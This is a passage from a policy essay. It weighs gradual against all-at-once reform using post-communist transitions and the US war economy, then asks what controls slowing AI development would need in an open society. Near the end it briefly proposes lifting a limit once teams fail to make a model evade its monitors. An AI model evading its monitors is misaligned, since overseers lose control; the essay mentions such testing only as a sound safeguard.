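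Spillovers can also make variety dangerous. If ten jurisdictions each have an independent 30% chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails is 97%. That risk is acceptable for a pension rule, because the other jurisdictions can help any that fail. But if the rule is meant to prevent the release of a model that helps make a pandemic virus, one failure is enough to harm everyone. Governments need a strict common minimum for such harms, even though they will learn less from trying different rules.

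### Paying for variety

Some variety requires very little sacrifice. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that, for many tasks, several models are equally accurate overall but make different predictions about individual people. An agency can use two such models without making worse decisions on average, and send the cases where their predictions differ to an official.

A second supplier is worth paying for only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a benefits agency has a 5% chance each year of a hidden fault that costs $1 billion if it lasts twelve months. Running a fifth of the claims through a second system would reveal the fault after one month, which saves about $46 million a year on average. If the second system costs $30 million a year, it is worth buying. But if it has the same fault half the time, the saving falls to $23 million and the agency loses money.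 Agencies should test whether two systems make the same errors before they pay for both. Kim and colleagues point out that benchmark operators could track shared errors with data they already collect.

Variety in law also has drawbacks. Companies must follow several sets of rules, which is hardest for small firms with few lawyers, and some people will live under the worse rule until the trial ends. Congress could limit these problems by setting national rules for AI and letting states apply to try something different for two or three years, as it did with welfare. States would have to publish their results in a common format and, where possible, choose at random who comes under the new rule. Congress would also have to wait for the results before changing the law for everyone, which it did not do with welfare in 1996.

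## What past transitions show about gradual and all-at-once reform

Trying a new rule in a few regions works only if a government can change one part of a system while the rest keeps running. In 1989 reformers in Eastern Europe disagreed about whether a whole economy could be changed this way. The state owned nearly all industry, officials controlled many prices, and people queued for basic goods. Most reformers wanted a market economy like those of Western Europe, but some wanted to introduce its parts gradually, in sequence, and others wanted to introduce them all at once. People soon called the all-at-once approach the "big bang" or "shock therapy".

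### Sachs's case for a single leap

The American economists David Lipton and Jeffrey Sachs advised Solidarity, the trade union whose leaders formed Poland's first non-communist government in September 1989. Their *Summary of the Proposed Economic Program of Solidarity* (1989) proposed "a sudden and comprehensive jump to a market economy" instead of muddling along.

*Creating a Market Economy in Eastern Europe* (1990) called the transition "a seamless web". A bank can't tell which factories deserve a loan while prices are unrealistic. Freeing prices during a shortage sets off inflation unless the government also cuts spending and credit. Those cuts close some factories, so workers need unemployment insurance, and new firms must be free to hire them.

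Hungary and Poland had already tried partial reform under communism, with poor results. Some managers of state factories opened private firms on the side, sold them the factory's scarce goods at the low official price, and resold the goods at the black-market price.

Lipton and Sachs also argued on political grounds that a weak new government can best take painful steps at the start of its term. If it waits, workers, managers and officials in declining industries will organize to stop it. Even so, they thought that selling the state's factories would take many years.

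### Murrell's case for gradualism

The economist Peter Murrell answered them by drawing on the ideas of Popper, the eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke and the philosopher Michael Oakeshott. His "bad bet" argument, in *An Antidote to Shock Therapy*, argues that most ways of rearranging a society's institutions would make it worse, and that nobody understands societies well enough to pick out the few good ones. The argument assumes only that existing institutions serve people to some degree.

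He also argued that people gain practical knowledge by working within particular institutions, and that this knowledge loses much of its value when those institutions disappear. A country can translate a foreign bankruptcy code in a few months but may need many years to produce judges who know how to apply it.

Murrell therefore recommended Popper's piecemeal method. He wanted governments to sell state firms one at a time and let new private firms grow alongside the rest. He would have kept workers' councils for a while where they already ran the factories, though he doubted they would survive competition in the long run.

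The two sides disagreed most deeply about what opposition to a reform means. In *The Economic Transformation of Eastern Europe* (1992), Sachs described organized interest groups as the major threat to Poland's transition. Murrell argued in *What is Shock Therapy?* (1993) that reform must involve the people it affects, because they know things that technocrats don't. Both views can be true of the same person. The manager of a failing steelworks wants to keep his subsidy, but he may also be the only person who knows that the steelworks heats half the town.

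### What an early way out is worth

Mathias Dewatripont and Gérard Roland modeled the choice between gradual and all-at-once reform in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (1995). Nobody in their model knows how a reform will turn out, and the government chooses how fast and in what order to introduce its parts. Gradual reform takes longer, but it lets the government reverse course early and at low cost.

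Suppose a reform is equally likely to turn out to be worth +10 or −10. A government that reverses it loses 2 after the first stage, or 8 once the whole reform is in place. If the government does everything at once, it gains 10 half the time. The other half, it reverses the reform and loses 8 instead of 10. The average result is a gain of 1.

If the government instead starts with one stage, and that stage reveals whether the reform works, it gains 10 half the time and loses only 2 the other half. The average is 4, minus the loss from delay. Gradual reform is therefore better if that loss is less than 3.

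However, reformers may learn little from the first stage of a reform if its parts work only together. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on a single day in September 1967, and switching only trucks first would have taught it nothing useful. The table shows variations on this example.

| Situation | All at once | Gradual, before subtracting the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|
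| First stage reveals the result | 1 | 4 |
| First stage gives the right answer 80% of the time | 1 | 2.2 |
| First stage reveals nothing | 1 | 1 |
| First stage reveals the result, but the reform has only a 40% chance of success | −0.8 | 2.8 |

If the first stage's result is right less than about two-thirds of the time, the government does best to ignore it, so the delay has no benefit. Dewatripont and Roland found that gradual reform can be easier to start, and the last row shows why. Voters would sensibly reject the whole package because it loses on average, but they might accept a first stage.

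Interdependence can also help gradual reformers. In *Ten Years After . . . Transition and Economics*, Roland (2001) points out that if half a reform can't last, voters who liked the first half must accept the rest or lose what they have gained. Reformers should therefore begin with the parts most likely to please people. Roland adds that it is inconsistent to warn both that half-finished reforms are unstable and that they will block further progress. But the managers who resold their factories' goods had a strong incentive to keep the economy half-reformed for as long as they could.

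According to Roland, supporters of the big bang wanted to use the early political opening to make reform irreversible. In the example, an irreversible reform is worth 0 on average instead of 1. That loss may be worth accepting if opponents would otherwise undo a good reform, but irreversibility also protects a bad one.

### Poland, Russia, China and Vietnam

Poland's program began on January 1, 1990. The government cut spending, tightened credit, opened the country to imports and let firms buy foreign currency freely. Shortages soon eased, as Lipton and Sachs had predicted. They had also predicted stable prices within months, but prices rose about 60% during 1991. By 1993 about 16% of workers were unemployed.

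The fall in output probably overstated the hardship, because wages had bought little when the shops were empty. Lipton and Sachs quote a Polish editor who cried at the new price of gasoline but was euphoric at filling up without queuing.

| Country | Main reform | What happened to output |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | Most measures together, January 1990 | Fell about 18% in two years, then regained its 1989 level by 1996 |
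| Russia | Most prices freed, January 1992 | About 45% below its 1989 level by 1998, and regained that level around 2007 |
| China | Gradual, from 1978 | Grew nearly 10% a year for two decades, with no recession |
| Vietnam | Most prices freed, 1989 | Kept growing at 5% to 6% a year |

Murrell argues that Poland's sudden reform was smaller than it looked. The last communist government had freed 60% of prices by mid-1989 and had given private firms the right to compete in every field. After the shock, the new government eased credit, and in August 1991 it raised the average tariff from 5% to 18%. Politicians repeatedly halted plans for mass privatization, and the state, managers and workers bargained over large firms instead. Murrell concludes that Polish society took back control of the reforms from the technocrats.

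Poland made a large jump to a market economy and then adjusted it piece by piece, while most prices stayed free and the currency stayed convertible. It could make these adjustments because its reformers had to answer to parliament, which passed the program, and to voters, who in 1993 gave power to the successors of the Communist Party. The new government kept the market economy.

Russia's parliament let President Boris Yeltsin carry out economic reform by decree for a year, according to the Wilson Center. When parliament tried to regain control, Yeltsin defeated its leaders by force in October 1993, and a new constitution let him continue reforming by decree. Prices rose about 26-fold during 1992, wiping out many people's savings. Male life expectancy fell from about 64 years in 1990 to under 58 in 1994, though researchers dispute how much of the fall was due to the reforms rather than to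 alcohol and other causes.

Some of the reformers' foreign advisers replied that Russia had never really applied shock therapy. They had a point, because the central bank kept lending heavily to state firms, which fed inflation. Murrell answers that Yeltsin's team had as much freedom to act as any reformers could hope for, so if it couldn't carry out the plan, the plan was at fault. A program whose parts all depend on one another is fragile because one missing part can spoil the others, which is also why Lipton and Sachs wanted to introduce it all at once.

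China's reforms began partly from below, when farmers in the village of Xiaogang secretly divided their collective's land among households in late 1978. Harvests rose, officials allowed the experiment to spread, and by 1983 nearly all Chinese farm households worked on similar terms. Factories had to deliver a quota at the planned price but could sell anything extra at the market price. As the extra output grew, most of the economy gradually moved to market prices.

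This method had drawbacks too. Officials bought goods at the planned price and resold them at the market price, much as Polish managers had done. Anger at this corruption helped bring protesters into the streets in 1989, and the government sent in the army. Although China tested economic policies step by step, its citizens had no similar way to change their rulers.

Gradual reform also needed a strong state. *Shock Therapy versus Gradualism Reconsidered* (Popov, 2007) describes a 1992 model by Kevin Murphy and two other economists, in which a government too weak to enforce the quotas loses materials to private buyers. State factories then run short, and total output falls. A weakening Soviet government would have had trouble copying China's method.

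### What the statistics can separate

Popov, an economist at Moscow's New Economic School, compared 28 countries, including China and Vietnam. Three measures accounted for 83% of the differences in how output changed between 1989 and 1996: how distorted the economy had been under planning, how high inflation went, and how strong the rule of law was compared with the level of democracy. Adding a measure of how far each country had freed its economy did not explain any more of the differences. But after the recession, countries that continued to free their economies grew faster. His earlier paper, *Shock Therapy Versus Gradualism* (2000), attributed more than 60% of the differences in performance to starting conditions.

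Other studies favor speed. In 1997 Martha de Melo and other economists at the World Bank found that starting conditions mattered most for inflation, but that economic liberalization mattered most for growth. Oleh Havrylyshyn argued for rapid reform in a debate published by the IMF (2004). He and a colleague had concluded in 2003 that good institutions helped but liberalization still mattered a great deal. Popov accepts that this conclusion is closer to the general view than his own.

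Differences in starting conditions make the comparison very hard. About 70% of Chinese workers were in farming when reform began, compared with about one in seven in Russia. A farming family can grow more to sell within a season, but a tank factory in the Urals can't quickly make something that people want to buy. Murrell pointed out that East Germany carried out the radical program most completely and suffered the worst collapse. But it also adopted the West German mark in July 1990 and converted wages at one to one, which left its factories with costs they could not cover.

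Governments also chose how fast to reform partly to suit their circumstances. *Reform policies, initial conditions, and transformational recession* (Katyshev and Polterovich, 2006) suggests that this may be why the pace of liberalization looks unimportant in the statistics. If doctors give the strongest drug to the patients who can best tolerate it, comparing patients will not show what the drug does. Katyshev and Polterovich also found that privatization policy affected how far output fell. As Popov notes, only China freed its prices slowly, so the studies contain hardly any examples of gradual price reform.

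From 1990 to 1995, Uzbekistan, one of the slowest reformers, lost 18% of its output, while the Baltic states, among the fastest, lost 36% to 60%. Estonians are now several times richer than Uzbeks, but they also started out richer.

These studies don't show that either speed is generally better. Vietnam moved fast and China slowly, and neither had a recession. The more consistent finding is that countries did better at either speed when the state could still collect taxes and enforce its rules.

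Popov's arithmetic suggests one limit on speed. Suppose a fifth of an economy can't compete at market prices, and the country invests a tenth of its income each year in firms that can. If the uncompetitive sector closes immediately, output takes seven years to recover. If that sector shrinks by 30% a year, output falls less and recovers in about five years. If the sector shrinks by 10% a year, output never falls, because new firms grow fast enough to replace the old ones.

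### The American war economy

The United States converted much of its economy faster than any of these countries, under central direction. Defense spending rose from less than 2% of national output in 1940 to about 37% in 1944. In January 1942, a month after the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt created the War Production Board to direct industry. In February the car companies stopped making civilian cars and turned their plants over to tanks, engines and aircraft parts. American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944.

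Winning the war was a much narrower aim than building Mannheim's planned society, and nearly everyone shared it. The government was the main customer, so nobody had to guess what millions of buyers would want, and officials could measure output by counting aircraft. Existing firms handled most of the production. Ford and General Motors kept their managers, engineers and suppliers, and with them the practical knowledge that Murrell feared reformers would destroy.

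The early American plans for allocating materials in the Second World War failed because military buyers gave top priority to more orders than the supply of steel, copper and aluminum could fill, which made the priority ratings useless. The War Production Board tried another system in 1942, then switched in 1943 to the Controlled Materials Plan, which gave each agency a fixed amount of the three metals to divide among its contractors. Meanwhile, a Senate committee led by Harry Truman investigated waste and faulty equipment, and the country held national elections in 1942 and 1944. The planners made serious mistakes, but critics could expose those mistakes and officials could correct them within months.

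Congress limited some of the powers in advance. The 1942 law that let the government allocate materials would have expired at the end of 1944 if Congress had not renewed it. In 1944, before the war ended, Congress also passed laws on settling canceled contracts and on education and loans for veterans. After Japan surrendered in August 1945, the War Production Board dropped most of its controls within weeks, and it closed in November.

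In a passage Murrell quotes, Hayek had warned that removing most wartime restrictions "at one stroke" might cause disruption that would discredit free enterprise. Price controls lasted longer, until the government ended most of them in late 1946, and consumer prices rose 18% that year. Unemployment stayed at about 4%, partly because households had saved for years and wanted to buy cars and refrigerators.

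Emergency powers did much worse damage outside the factories. In 1942 the government began forcing about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, into camps. Congress did not apologize and pay compensation to the survivors until 1988.

### When nobody chose the change

In all these cases a government chose the reform, even if events forced it to act. Poland's leaders, for example, could have kept price controls for another year. With AI, companies may transform work whatever a legislature decides, so that the legislature can choose only how to respond.

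This weakens the case for gradual reform, because the old system may not be worth returning to. In the earlier example, a government that abandoned a failed reform got back what it had before. Suppose instead that the old system is failing, and returning to it means a further loss of 4. Reversing after the first stage now loses 6 in total, so gradual reform is worth 2 on average, before subtracting any loss from delay. All-at-once reform is worth 0, because the government would keep a failed reform and lose 10 rather than reverse it and lose 12. If returning to the old system meant a further loss of 8, reversing after the first stage would lose 10, the same as keeping a failed reform, and gradual reform would have no advantage.

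Lipton and Sachs thought Poland needed rapid, comprehensive reform because prices were out of control and the planned economy was breaking down. An unemployment fund that depends on wages could also reach the point where small changes are not enough if AI replaced enough workers. But a government that abandons a failed first stage can try a different reform, so small steps remain valuable while there is still time for a second attempt.

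Lack of experience is a stronger argument against all-at-once reform. Eastern European reformers had working market economies next door to study and copy, and they were still badly surprised. Roland's list of what economists failed to foresee includes the huge fall in output and the growth of organized crime where they had expected markets. Popov (2009), in *Lessons from the Transition Economies*, adds that policies that worked in Slovenia can't be expected to work in Mongolia. No country has yet moved to an economy run largely by AI, so reformers have nothing comparable to copy.

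The war economy is a useful precedent for planning a single domain. For example, a government could direct software companies to secure the computer systems of every hospital and power station within a year, because they already have the skills. But it is a poor precedent for deciding how people should live if most jobs disappear, because people disagree about that and there would be no event like an enemy's surrender to mark when emergency powers should end.

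Popov's arithmetic applies no matter who starts the change. If AI makes a fifth of a country's jobs obsolete in one year, new employers and training courses may need many years to catch up. A government could slow the job losses by temporarily paying some firms to keep their staff, but it would have to reduce the payments on a schedule to avoid the kind of permanent subsidy that Sachs feared.

Reformers can make some changes all at once and others gradually. If a country wants to finance its unemployment fund from company profits instead of wages, it should start the new tax on the day it ends the old contributions, because a gap would empty the fund. But it can change the size of the benefit later, and test different retraining courses in a few regions first. Putting all of this into one law might help a government use a brief majority in parliament, but if unemployment then stayed high,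 officials would struggle to tell which part had failed.

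## Whether slowing AI takes more control than an open society can accept

Slowing AI would give reformers more time to see what their measures do. But somebody has to make the fastest developers wait, check that they are waiting, and keep others from overtaking them. If that takes secret inspections and officials with wide discretion, a slowdown could damage the free society its supporters want to protect. In the introduction to *The Open Society*, Popper complained about people who argued that democracy could fight totalitarianism only by copying its methods.

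By Popper's standards, people must be able to criticize such a power and peacefully remove those who run it. In chapter 17 of the second volume, he distinguished two ways a state can intervene. It can lay down general rules that everyone knows in advance, or give officials discretion to pursue some goal. He preferred rules wherever they would work, because people can discuss a rule, watch its effects and amend it. Officials' day-to-day decisions change quickly, and the public rarely learns the reasons for them. He accepted that governments can't avoid discretion altogether.

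### How long the leaders could wait alone

The mildest kind of slowdown, a company's voluntary delay, requires no new controls. Anthropic voluntarily delayed training by six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

How much time a voluntary slowdown can gain depends on how far behind the other companies are. If one company waits alone, its American rivals could catch up within a few months. If all the leading American companies waited, Chinese companies would be the next to catch up. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months.

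Suppose the followers are three months behind and keep going at full speed. If the leaders stop completely, the followers draw level in three months. If the leaders continue at half speed, this takes six months, but in that time the leaders advance by only three months' worth. Either way, the most advanced AI arrives three months later than it would have. In general, if the followers are g months behind and the leaders slow to a fraction s of their old speed, the followers catch up after

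g ÷ (1 − s) months

and the total delay is always g. A gentler slowdown lasts longer but doesn't gain any more time.

The real delay might be somewhat longer, because the leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released, and followers who train on the leaders' answers would have less to copy. But officials in the unemployment insurance example need three years for one round of trial and correction, so even a year's delay would cover only a third of a round.

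Even if the leading developers wait, others can also still reach the abilities the leaders already have. If today's best model could help a hacker break into a hospital's computer network, a follower's model will probably be able to do the same before long. If its developer publishes the weights, anyone can download it. A longer slowdown therefore has to bind more developers, which takes more power.

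### When rivals agree to wait

American antitrust law may forbid competitors from agreeing to slow down together. On September 18, 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, in a proposed class action for all such subscribers. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies agreed to make slower progress than competition would have produced, and that this makes the subscriptions worth less. Most of the alleged coordination took place in public on September 12, when Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown and the leaders of the other companies endorsed it.

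The subscribers object to rivals agreeing to slow down together, which their complaint calls a "shortcut" in which companies "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability" (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They have no objection to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

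The subscribers may struggle to prove that an agreement existed, since executives can praise the same idea without promising one another anything. If they do prove one, the companies can't defend it on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case about a professional society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that companies can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and left it to Congress to make exceptions.

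A private agreement would also do badly by Popper's standards. A few executives would decide how fast a technology that affects everyone should develop, perhaps in meetings with no public record, and voters could not dismiss them. The subscribers' lawyer, Nick Rowley, made a similar complaint about "private self-serving agreements" on safety.

Amodei has asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss certain safety questions, and says officials wouldn't need to take part. Altman replied that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for a waiver to start work. It would be safer for officials to attend the discussions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US government used a 1950 law to let competing suppliers of medical equipment coordinate. Under that law, the attorney general had to find that no agreement less harmful to competition would work, a government sponsor had to supervise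 the meetings, and the agreement expired after five years unless officials renewed it. AI companies could work under similar conditions, with a much shorter time limit.

### Licenses and the power to block

On September 29 the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. Amodei now argues that only a law can ensure that everyone complies, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Such a law may become more likely in January, when the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

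Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days is fairly close to what Popper wanted, because every leading company would face the same wait and could plan for it. An agency would still use discretion when it judged whether a model was capable enough for the rule to apply, or when it lengthened the wait.

The proposed power to block training and releases involves much more discretion. Parekh reports that government testers or licensed private ones would hold it. An official with that power could tell a company that approval would come sooner if its chatbot stopped criticizing the president. Something similar has happened with broadcasting licenses. In September 1972, while The Washington Post was investigating the Watergate break-in, President Richard Nixon said on tape that the paper would have "damnable" problems, because it owned a television station whose license was due for renewal.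 People with ties to Nixon then challenged the licenses of two of the Post company's Florida stations. The company kept the licenses after a long and expensive fight.

A legislature can reduce this danger by requiring the agency to publish its standards in advance, decide by a deadline and give written reasons. The agency would have to keep some test questions secret, because developers could otherwise train a model to pass them and because some of the questions describe how to make weapons. School exams work the same way, since students know the syllabus and the pass mark in advance but not the questions.

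David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the government to regulate in its favor. He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs and small ones can't. Fixed costs do weigh more on small companies. A $20 million yearly bill for tests and audits would take 0.1% of revenue from a company that earns $20 billion, and half the revenue of one that earns $40 million.

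Amodei answers that the law would cover only companies at or near the frontier. This protects a small business that adapts a model for dentists, but a company that is catching up would have to start paying for tests just as it began to threaten the leaders. The government could pay for a newcomer's first tests. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

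It is also hard to say where the frontier begins. In October Sacks objected to a draft bill that would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. He said Anthropic had written the bill and warned that it would eventually reach much smaller companies (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). An Nvidia H100 chip working at 40% of its top speed would take about seven million hours to do 10²⁵ operations. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can already afford.

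Cheaper computing is therefore a reason to raise the threshold over time. But better algorithms let developers build a more dangerous model with the same number of operations, which is a reason to lower it. No fixed number can account for both. The rules might work better if they covered any company that spends more than a set amount on training and any model that shows dangerous abilities on a published test.

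*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers product liability to official approval. Liability does well by Popper's standards because courts apply a general rule in public and nobody needs permission to build anything. In the European Union, strict liability rules, which don't require victims to prove carelessness, take effect on December 9, 2026. However, a court can order payment only after the harm, and no company could pay for a pandemic. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his view that a company that has obeyed every AI regulation should still be liable for carelessness.

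A ban would go further than a license. Representative Ro Khanna has planned a bill that would forbid self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist (Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). Such a law would need to define self-improving AI precisely, because AI already writes much of the code that companies use to train new AI, and an engineer should be able to tell before starting work whether that work would be a crime.

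### Inspecting a worldwide limit

In chapter 9 of *The Open Society*, Popper regarded institutions to prevent international aggression as feasible rather than Utopian. A limit on AI could be similar if it forbade a few identifiable acts and otherwise left countries to run their own affairs.

Arms control shows that inspectors can verify a narrow promise without seeing everything. From 1988 to 2001, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in the Russian town of Votkinsk, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived beside a plant in Magna, Utah. They checked departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and did not need to learn what else the plants did. By contrast, the 1972 treaty against biological weapons included no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built an enormous germ-weapons program after signing it.

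A slowdown in AI would be harder to verify than a limit on missiles but easier than a ban on germ weapons. The largest data centers use as much electricity as a city, so they are hard to hide, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the most advanced machines for making chips. But a data center looks much the same from outside whether it is answering customers' questions or training a new model. Inspectors would have to see records of what the chips were doing without reading customers' private data. Amodei thinks the main way to verify a slowdown is to station evaluators inside companies. An authoritarian government might not let evaluators in, or let them publish what they found.

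Inspection would also become more intrusive over time. Suppose a forbidden model takes 100,000 chips to train this year, and better algorithms cut that number by two-thirds every year. After five years, a developer would need only about 400 chips. Inspectors who had begun with a few dozen huge sites would have to search ordinary office buildings. Governments could avoid that by stopping research on better algorithms, but then they would have to censor scientific papers. Scientists could not openly discuss whether the ban still made sense. Limiting chip production would postpone this choice, but it would make computing scarcer for everybody. An open society could probably live with a narrow limit of a few years. An indefinite halt would be much harder to accept, because governments would eventually have to police small computers or censor research.

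Britain's planned "Manchester Compact" is far milder. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree that people must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists the principles: people should be able to notice when AI goes wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check their work, and AI should serve good purposes. So far these principles have no means of enforcement. Burnham also says elected governments must shape AI's future, but the G20 includes China and Saudi Arabia, which are not democracies.

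Burnham told a parliamentary committee that developers should concentrate AI models in the hands of good actors, according to a transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. This is sensible advice about a model that could help make a virus. As a general rule, however, it requires someone to decide who the good actors are, and that person may decide wrongly. It therefore brings back the question "Who should rule?", which Popper wanted to replace.

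| Form of slowing | Power it needs | Can outsiders criticize it? | Rules or discretion? | Who can remove those in charge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company waits by choice | None | If the company explains itself | The company's discretion | Directors and shareholders |
| Rivals agree to wait | An exception to antitrust law | Only if they publish their discussions | Private discretion | Nobody outside the companies |
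| Disclosure and liability laws | Fines and damages | Yes | Mostly rules | Voters, through the legislature |
| Waiting period set by law | Inspectors in a few companies | Yes | Rules, unless an agency can extend the wait | Voters, through the legislature |
| Licenses for the largest training runs | Authority to stop private research | Partly, since some evidence is dangerous to publish | Considerable discretion while tests are poor | Voters, indirectly |
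| Verified international limit | Inspections in every major AI country | Hardly, where governments censor | Rules at first, with more discretion as training gets cheaper | Governments, and citizens only where they can dismiss theirs |

An international limit on AI also needs a way for countries to leave in case it proves to be a mistake. The nuclear nonproliferation treaty lets a country leave with three months' notice, and North Korea used that clause in 2003. A longer notice period would make a limit on AI more reliable but harder to correct.

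### Power that builds up without a slowdown

Leaving AI alone could also concentrate power. In chapter 17, Popper argued that unlimited freedom defeats itself, because the strong are then free to bully the weak. He applied this to economic power as well as violence, and concluded that the state must protect people from both. But he called state power a dangerous but necessary evil, and thought that too much government planning would destroy freedom.

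Fast progress makes a small lead more valuable. If AI speeds up technological progress tenfold, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, a company's three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace, and its rivals might never catch up. Slowing the leading companies could therefore preserve competition, provided that their rivals were free to close the gap.

A company can also gain power from models it keeps to itself. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their strongest internal models can no longer be safely released. On November 30 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to set up an emergency review group. A less scrupulous company or government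 might have kept the attack secret. If developers stop releasing models but keep building them, the public learns less while the developers' advantage grows. A rule that slows training avoids this problem, but restricting only release makes it worse.

Governments may gain even more from AI. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 full-time employees and more than 170,000 informers to watch 16 million people. AI could read messages and track faces for a tiny fraction of what that cost. Monitoring several hundred large data centers would take far less surveillance than using AI to monitor everybody. The strength of the surveillance objection to inspections also depends on whether the inspections or the mass surveillance would be easier to end.

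A disaster could also bring harsher controls than an early and limited slowdown would. Burnham told the committee that Britain's cyber security center had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. After a much worse attack, a frightened legislature might grant sweeping powers within days, with little thought about how to end them.

These dangers don't justify every kind of slowdown. The worst arrangement would halt private AI research but exempt the armed forces, because the government would then have the most capable AI and no outside company would be able to tell what that AI could do. Any law that slows AI should cover the state's own projects, and its inspectors should report to the legislature as well as the executive.

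Amodei rejects a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. This is a strong objection to a long halt by democracies alone, but a weaker one to a delay shorter than their lead over those states. It doesn't apply to an agreement that China also follows and inspectors can check.

### How to tell whether a temporary measure has become permanent

Legislators may renew a temporary law out of habit. The British prime minister Robert Peel brought back income tax in 1842 as a three-year measure. The tax still formally lapses every April, and Parliament renews it each year. A law that slowed AI should therefore state what evidence would end the slowdown. It might lift a limit once two independent teams had tried for six months to make a model evade its monitors and had failed. Before any renewal, someone who doesn't run the program should publish a report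 on what people learned during the delay.

The public also needs to see most of the evidence. Popper opened the first volume of *The Open Society* with a remark by the Athenian leader Pericles that only a few people may originate a policy, but "we are all able to judge it". Liam Byrne, a member of the parliamentary committee, complained to Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's recent evidence. Burnham replied that he had been talking directly with the companies, including Anthropic. A rule about redactions would be better than private talks. A law could let companies withhold commercial details for eighteen months and then require publication, since details of an old model soon lose their value to competitors. Instructions for making weapons would stay secret.

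Court review works only if judges hear both sides. Between 1979 and 2012, the US court that authorizes foreign-intelligence surveillance received almost 34,000 applications and refused 11. It normally heard only from the government. A company has a strong incentive to sue when an agency blocks its AI model, but nobody has the same incentive when the agency approves a dangerous one. The law should let states and citizens' groups challenge approvals in court.

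Emergency powers can outlast an emergency, as they did in France. The government declared a state of emergency after the terrorist attacks in Paris in November 2015, and parliament extended it six times. Just before it ended in November 2017, parliament wrote milder versions of several of its powers into ordinary law. Some of these were due to expire, but parliament made them permanent in 2021.

Similar signs would show that a slowdown of AI had become permanent. Legislators might renew it without new evidence, or officials might set a new condition for ending it after developers had met the first one. The share of evidence that the public can't see might rise every year. Inspectors' records of who uses large computers might also start appearing in tax or immigration cases, which would mean officials had found another reason to keep the system.
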